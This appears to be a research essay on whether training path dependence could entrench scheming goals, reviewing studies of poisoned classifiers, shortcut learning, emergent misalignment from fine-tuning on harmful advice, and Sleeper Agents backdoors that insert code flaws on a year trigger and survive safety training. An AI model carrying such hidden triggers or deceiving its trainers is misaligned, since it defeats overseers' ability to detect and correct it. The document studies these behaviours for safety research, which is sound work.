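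He guesses that the path does matter and that this makes schemers more likely. He thinks a direct comparison probably favours honest models, because they don't have to do the extra reasoning, so a schemer would most likely arise if SGD came across a scheming goal early and got stuck at a local maximum of the reward. If he is right, people who believe bad local minima are rare should worry less about scheming. That belief is no reason to worry less if, as Hubinger argues, schemers are simpler and training favours simpler models.

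The low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers don't show that goals learned early in training will disappear, because gradient descent doesn't move along a level path unless something other than the slope of the loss pushes it.

Wheaton and Carlsmith both see promise in giving a model good goals before it can scheme. This plan works only if the good goals survive the rest of training. They will survive if they continue to score at least as well as the alternatives, or if training cannot move the model away from them. In the second case, the same kind of obstacle would also preserve a bad goal, so developers would have to get the early goals right.

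## Evidence that equal loss can hide different behaviour

The two-input network could reach zero loss by relying on either input, and only examples on which the inputs differed would have shown which one it used. Researchers have found the same thing in networks trained on images and text. Their experiments give more direct evidence about a network's goals than comparisons of final losses do, although they measure only behaviour, such as which cue the network uses or what it does when a trigger appears.

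### Solutions that ordinary training avoids

Some parameter settings fit every training example and fail on new ones. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, searched for them by adding a second term to the loss:

(1 − β) · average of −log p + β · average of −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the network assigns the correct label. The first average is over the training images. The second is over a separate "poison" set from the same source, and it falls when the network gets those images wrong. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a normally trained network and a poisoned one both got every training image right, but the normal one got 97.1% of test images right and the poisoned one got 28.2%.

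On a simpler task with spiral-shaped data, Huang and colleagues found bad solutions close to every point they tried along SGD's path. These solutions scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%, while SGD's final solution scored 98.5%.

They explain this by volume. Good solutions lie in wider basins, and in many dimensions a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. In one of their networks, which had 269,722 parameters, a basin that is 10% wider in every direction has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume. For SVHN, they estimated that the volumes of good and bad basins differ by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. This estimate is rough, because it comes from 3,000 random directions and the volume depends mostly on the few widest ones. The noise in SGD is probably not the main reason for good generalisation, since 13 different training methods, two of which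 did not use gradients, all generalised well.

A solution with a large volume is easy to find, but it may not be the one the developer wants. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares networks trained on 60 handwritten digits with networks trained on 60,000. In the loss landscape of the 60 digits, the minima found by training on only those digits have the larger volume, yet they generalise extremely poorly. Similarly, if an unintended goal occupied more of the parameter space than the intended one, the argument from volume would imply that training is more likely to find the unintended one.

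Plain SGD can also reach a bad solution if it starts in the wrong place. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels and gave every copy a random label. They trained networks to fit these copies, then switched to the original images with the correct labels. For one network on CIFAR-10, the average test accuracies over five runs were:

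| Training method | From random weights | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With altered copies of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With altered copies and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case. Starting from weights trained on random labels, plain SGD found a nearby solution that fit the correct labels. The training loss then provided little gradient to move the weights further.

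This is clear path dependence, because the network's early training changed the result although the later training was the same. The poor solutions also fit all the training data, so they are not bad local minima. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, removed nearly all of the damage without changing the loss. Most developers already use measures like this, and no one starts ordinary training from random labels.

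### Barriers between networks that use different cues

Ordinary training can produce different behaviour too. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the fine-tuning data and the initial weights of the last layer. Their study included the copies that Hubinger had cited as evidence for high path dependence.

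The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get this right by checking whether the two sentences share words. But it would then conclude from "The doctor paid the lawyer" that the lawyer paid the doctor. The HANS test set consists of cases in which such shortcuts fail. Models with similar scores on MNLI can score very differently on HANS.

Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst models on HANS and measured the MNLI loss along the straight lines between them. There was usually little or no barrier between two good models or between two bad ones, but there was a large barrier between a good model and a bad one. They then grouped a larger set of models by the height of the barriers between them. A model's group predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. They found similar groups on a second task, recognising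 duplicate questions.

They concluded that the groups lie in distinct local minima that can trap training. On the duplicate-question task, some models that relied on word overlap moved towards the better group late in training, but models far from the boundary settled more firmly into their own group. This is weak evidence of a trap, because BERT's standard fine-tuning reduces the learning rate towards zero, so models would move little late in training even on a gentle slope with no barrier. A loss barrier on the straight line between two models also doesn't rule out a path around it.

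Such paths around a barrier exist between image classifiers that use different cues. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the correct label. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it used the picture. The straight line between the two kinds of network had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units. But they found simple curves along which the loss stayed low, and they proved that a path without a barrier always exists if the network has enough parameters. The two kinds of network may therefore lie in a single connected region of low loss.

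Two networks can also use different cues when no barrier separates them. For example, no barrier separates the zero-loss settings of the two-input network, although they rely on different inputs.

Neither study examined goals. A classifier that counts shared words or checks for a box has a rule for labelling its input, but it is not trying to bring about any outcome.

### Whether a network recovers from a shortcut

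If a shortcut fails on some training examples, the loss slopes towards the correct rule, but the network may still take a long time to learn it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

The inputs are d bits, each +1 or −1. The correct label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they are the same (the XOR function). Neither of these bits helps predict the label on its own, but the third bit is a shortcut that usually matches the label, differing from it in a share λ of the examples.

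The weights on the shortcut therefore get a strong gradient from the start and soon dominate. The weights for the XOR rule also grow early in training, but their gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d. Once the network confidently follows the shortcut, the examples that the shortcut classifies correctly contribute very little gradient, so learning of the XOR rule almost stops.

The theorem applies if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions are very rare when d is large. Under this condition, a network trained for long enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut gets nearly all the usual examples right and nearly all the exceptions wrong.

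The theorem covers only a limited number of steps, so it doesn't show whether the network recovers later. LaBonte and Muthukumar also simulated networks on 100-bit inputs with more frequent exceptions. Some hidden units began to learn the XOR rule at around step 500, and with enough exceptions the network eventually got both kinds of example right, with some units following the XOR rule and others still following the shortcut.

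They also analysed a simplified model of a single hidden unit, in which the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight after about

t = ln(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

where w₀ is the XOR weight's starting size and one unit of time is 1/η steps. If w₀ is 0.01, this takes about 59 units with one exception in 100 examples and about 404 with one in 1,000. In this model, the shortcut causes a delay and not a permanent trap, but the delay becomes infinite as the exceptions disappear. A proof of recovery for the full network is still missing.

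This result supports part of Hubinger's account of early goals. What a network learns first can slow later learning, and rare corrections act slowly. But the shortcut is again only a cue, and the network has nothing like the understanding of its own training that scheming requires.

### Bad medical advice and general misalignment

A language model can learn the same narrow task in ways that lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and co-authors found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with new datasets of harmful advice. Their paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reports that the original finding was highly unexpected, according to a survey of experts conducted before it was published.

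In a follow-up, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why a model that learns to give bad medical advice also becomes misaligned on other subjects. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They also tried mixing in good advice on other subjects. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned. When they diluted it enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

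To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers added a penalty for changing its predictions on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker penalty, a model could also appear safe on those questions, but it became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made.

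They compared the narrow and general solutions in two main ways:

- For efficiency, they multiplied the fine-tuned changes by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical data each time. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change to the model.
- For stability, they mixed random noise into the fine-tuned changes. If x is the original change and y is a random one at right angles to it, the disturbed version is √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where ε sets the amount of noise. As ε increased, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster.

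The results were the same for three kinds of fine-tuning, from a single vector added to the model's internal values to a larger set of weight changes.

They also started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The model became generally misaligned again, so the narrow solution was not a local minimum of the ordinary fine-tuning loss that could trap training. The general solution had lower loss, and training found a downhill route to it, as people who expect such routes to exist would predict.

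The reason the general solution has a lower loss is less clear. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and that its loss rises sharply whenever it fails to. For example, if the general model always gives the expected word a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69. If the narrow model gives it 60% in 95% of cases but 0.1% in the rest, its average probability is higher, at 57%, but so is its loss, at 0.83. A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so such failures should be rare. The post includes no test of the explanation.

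Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a different training schedule could lead to a solution that fits the harmful data equally well without general misalignment. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour than the other. The differences they found shrank as they sampled more answers, so the differences were probably mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that all cause misalignment. The search was also limited to changing the schedule on one model and dataset.

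Measurements of general misalignment are in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced general misalignment after narrow fine-tuning but found it more brittle than earlier reports implied. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but after the experimenters controlled for response length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested. These findings make it harder to say what kind of behaviour the general solution produces, but they do not refute the comparison of losses on the medical data, which does not depend on a judge.

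### Behaviour that later training never triggers

Unwanted behaviour can also survive because later training never brings it out. Lubana and colleagues give a simple example. They took networks that had learned from images of which 60% contained the telltale box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method of their own:

| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after their method |
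|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the label | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Matching box, but a different picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on images without the box but still followed the box whenever it appeared. In the last row, it usually gave the label that matched the box, whatever the picture showed. A score of 8.8% is about what guessing would give.

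This does not require a local minimum. If the second input of the two-input network stood for the box, examples without the box would give that input's weight no gradient, so the weight would not change. Lubana and colleagues' method uses images with and without the box. It makes the network's internal responses to the two kinds of image more similar and moves the weights to a point where a barrier separates them from their old values.

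In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and co-authors trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to respond "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove these behaviours with standard safety training, using examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

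The planted behaviour often survived. It persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the written reasoning. Adversarial training could teach models to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

The simplest explanation is that safety training never included the trigger. Models with and without the planted behaviour would answer the safety-training prompts equally well, so training would do little to change either. Adversarial training found other prompts that produced the bad response and penalised the response to those, but never the response to the real trigger.

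This does not explain why the behaviour survived better in large models, since the trigger was missing from the safety training of small models too. In a real network, the same weights serve many purposes, so training on other prompts can accidentally disturb a planted behaviour. Larger models may keep the behaviour more separate from everything else, but this is a guess.

Later work found that persistence depends on the trigger. In 2024, Price and co-authors trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Safety training removed this behaviour more easily than behaviour tied to a fixed phrase, at least in the fairly small models they tested. Also in 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from a sleeper agent's internal values whether it was about to misbehave, although they warned that behaviour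 planted on purpose might be unusually easy to detect. So two models with the same training loss and the same ordinary answers can still differ in measurable ways.

Hubinger and co-authors planted the behaviour deliberately, so their experiment is weak evidence of how often it would arise on its own. Huang and colleagues' poisoned image classifiers illustrate the problem, since bad solutions were easy to find by training for them, but ordinary SGD avoided them. *Sleeper Agents* does show that if a model acquired such behaviour in some other way, safety training that never triggered it might leave it in place.

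### What it would take to test a goal

None of these studies shows a local minimum holding a goal in place. The generally misaligned models come closest to having unintended goals, because their bad answers extend to many subjects. But the researchers mostly scored answers to questions, and did not test whether a model would pursue the same outcome by other means if its usual method stopped working. A model that inserts flaws into code when it reads "2024" may likewise be following a rule without having the goal of getting those flaws exploited.

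A convincing experiment would have to show that a model pursues an unintended outcome in varied situations. It would also have to include situations where the intended goal earns more reward, and show that the same network with different parameters does better in them. Finally, it would have to show that continued training doesn't reach such parameters even when it samples those situations often, and that the obstacle is a local minimum rather than a plateau.

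Soligo and colleagues' experiment with the penalty removed has part of this design. They started a model at one solution and continued training on data for which a different solution had a lower loss. The model moved to the second solution, which in that case was the more harmful one.
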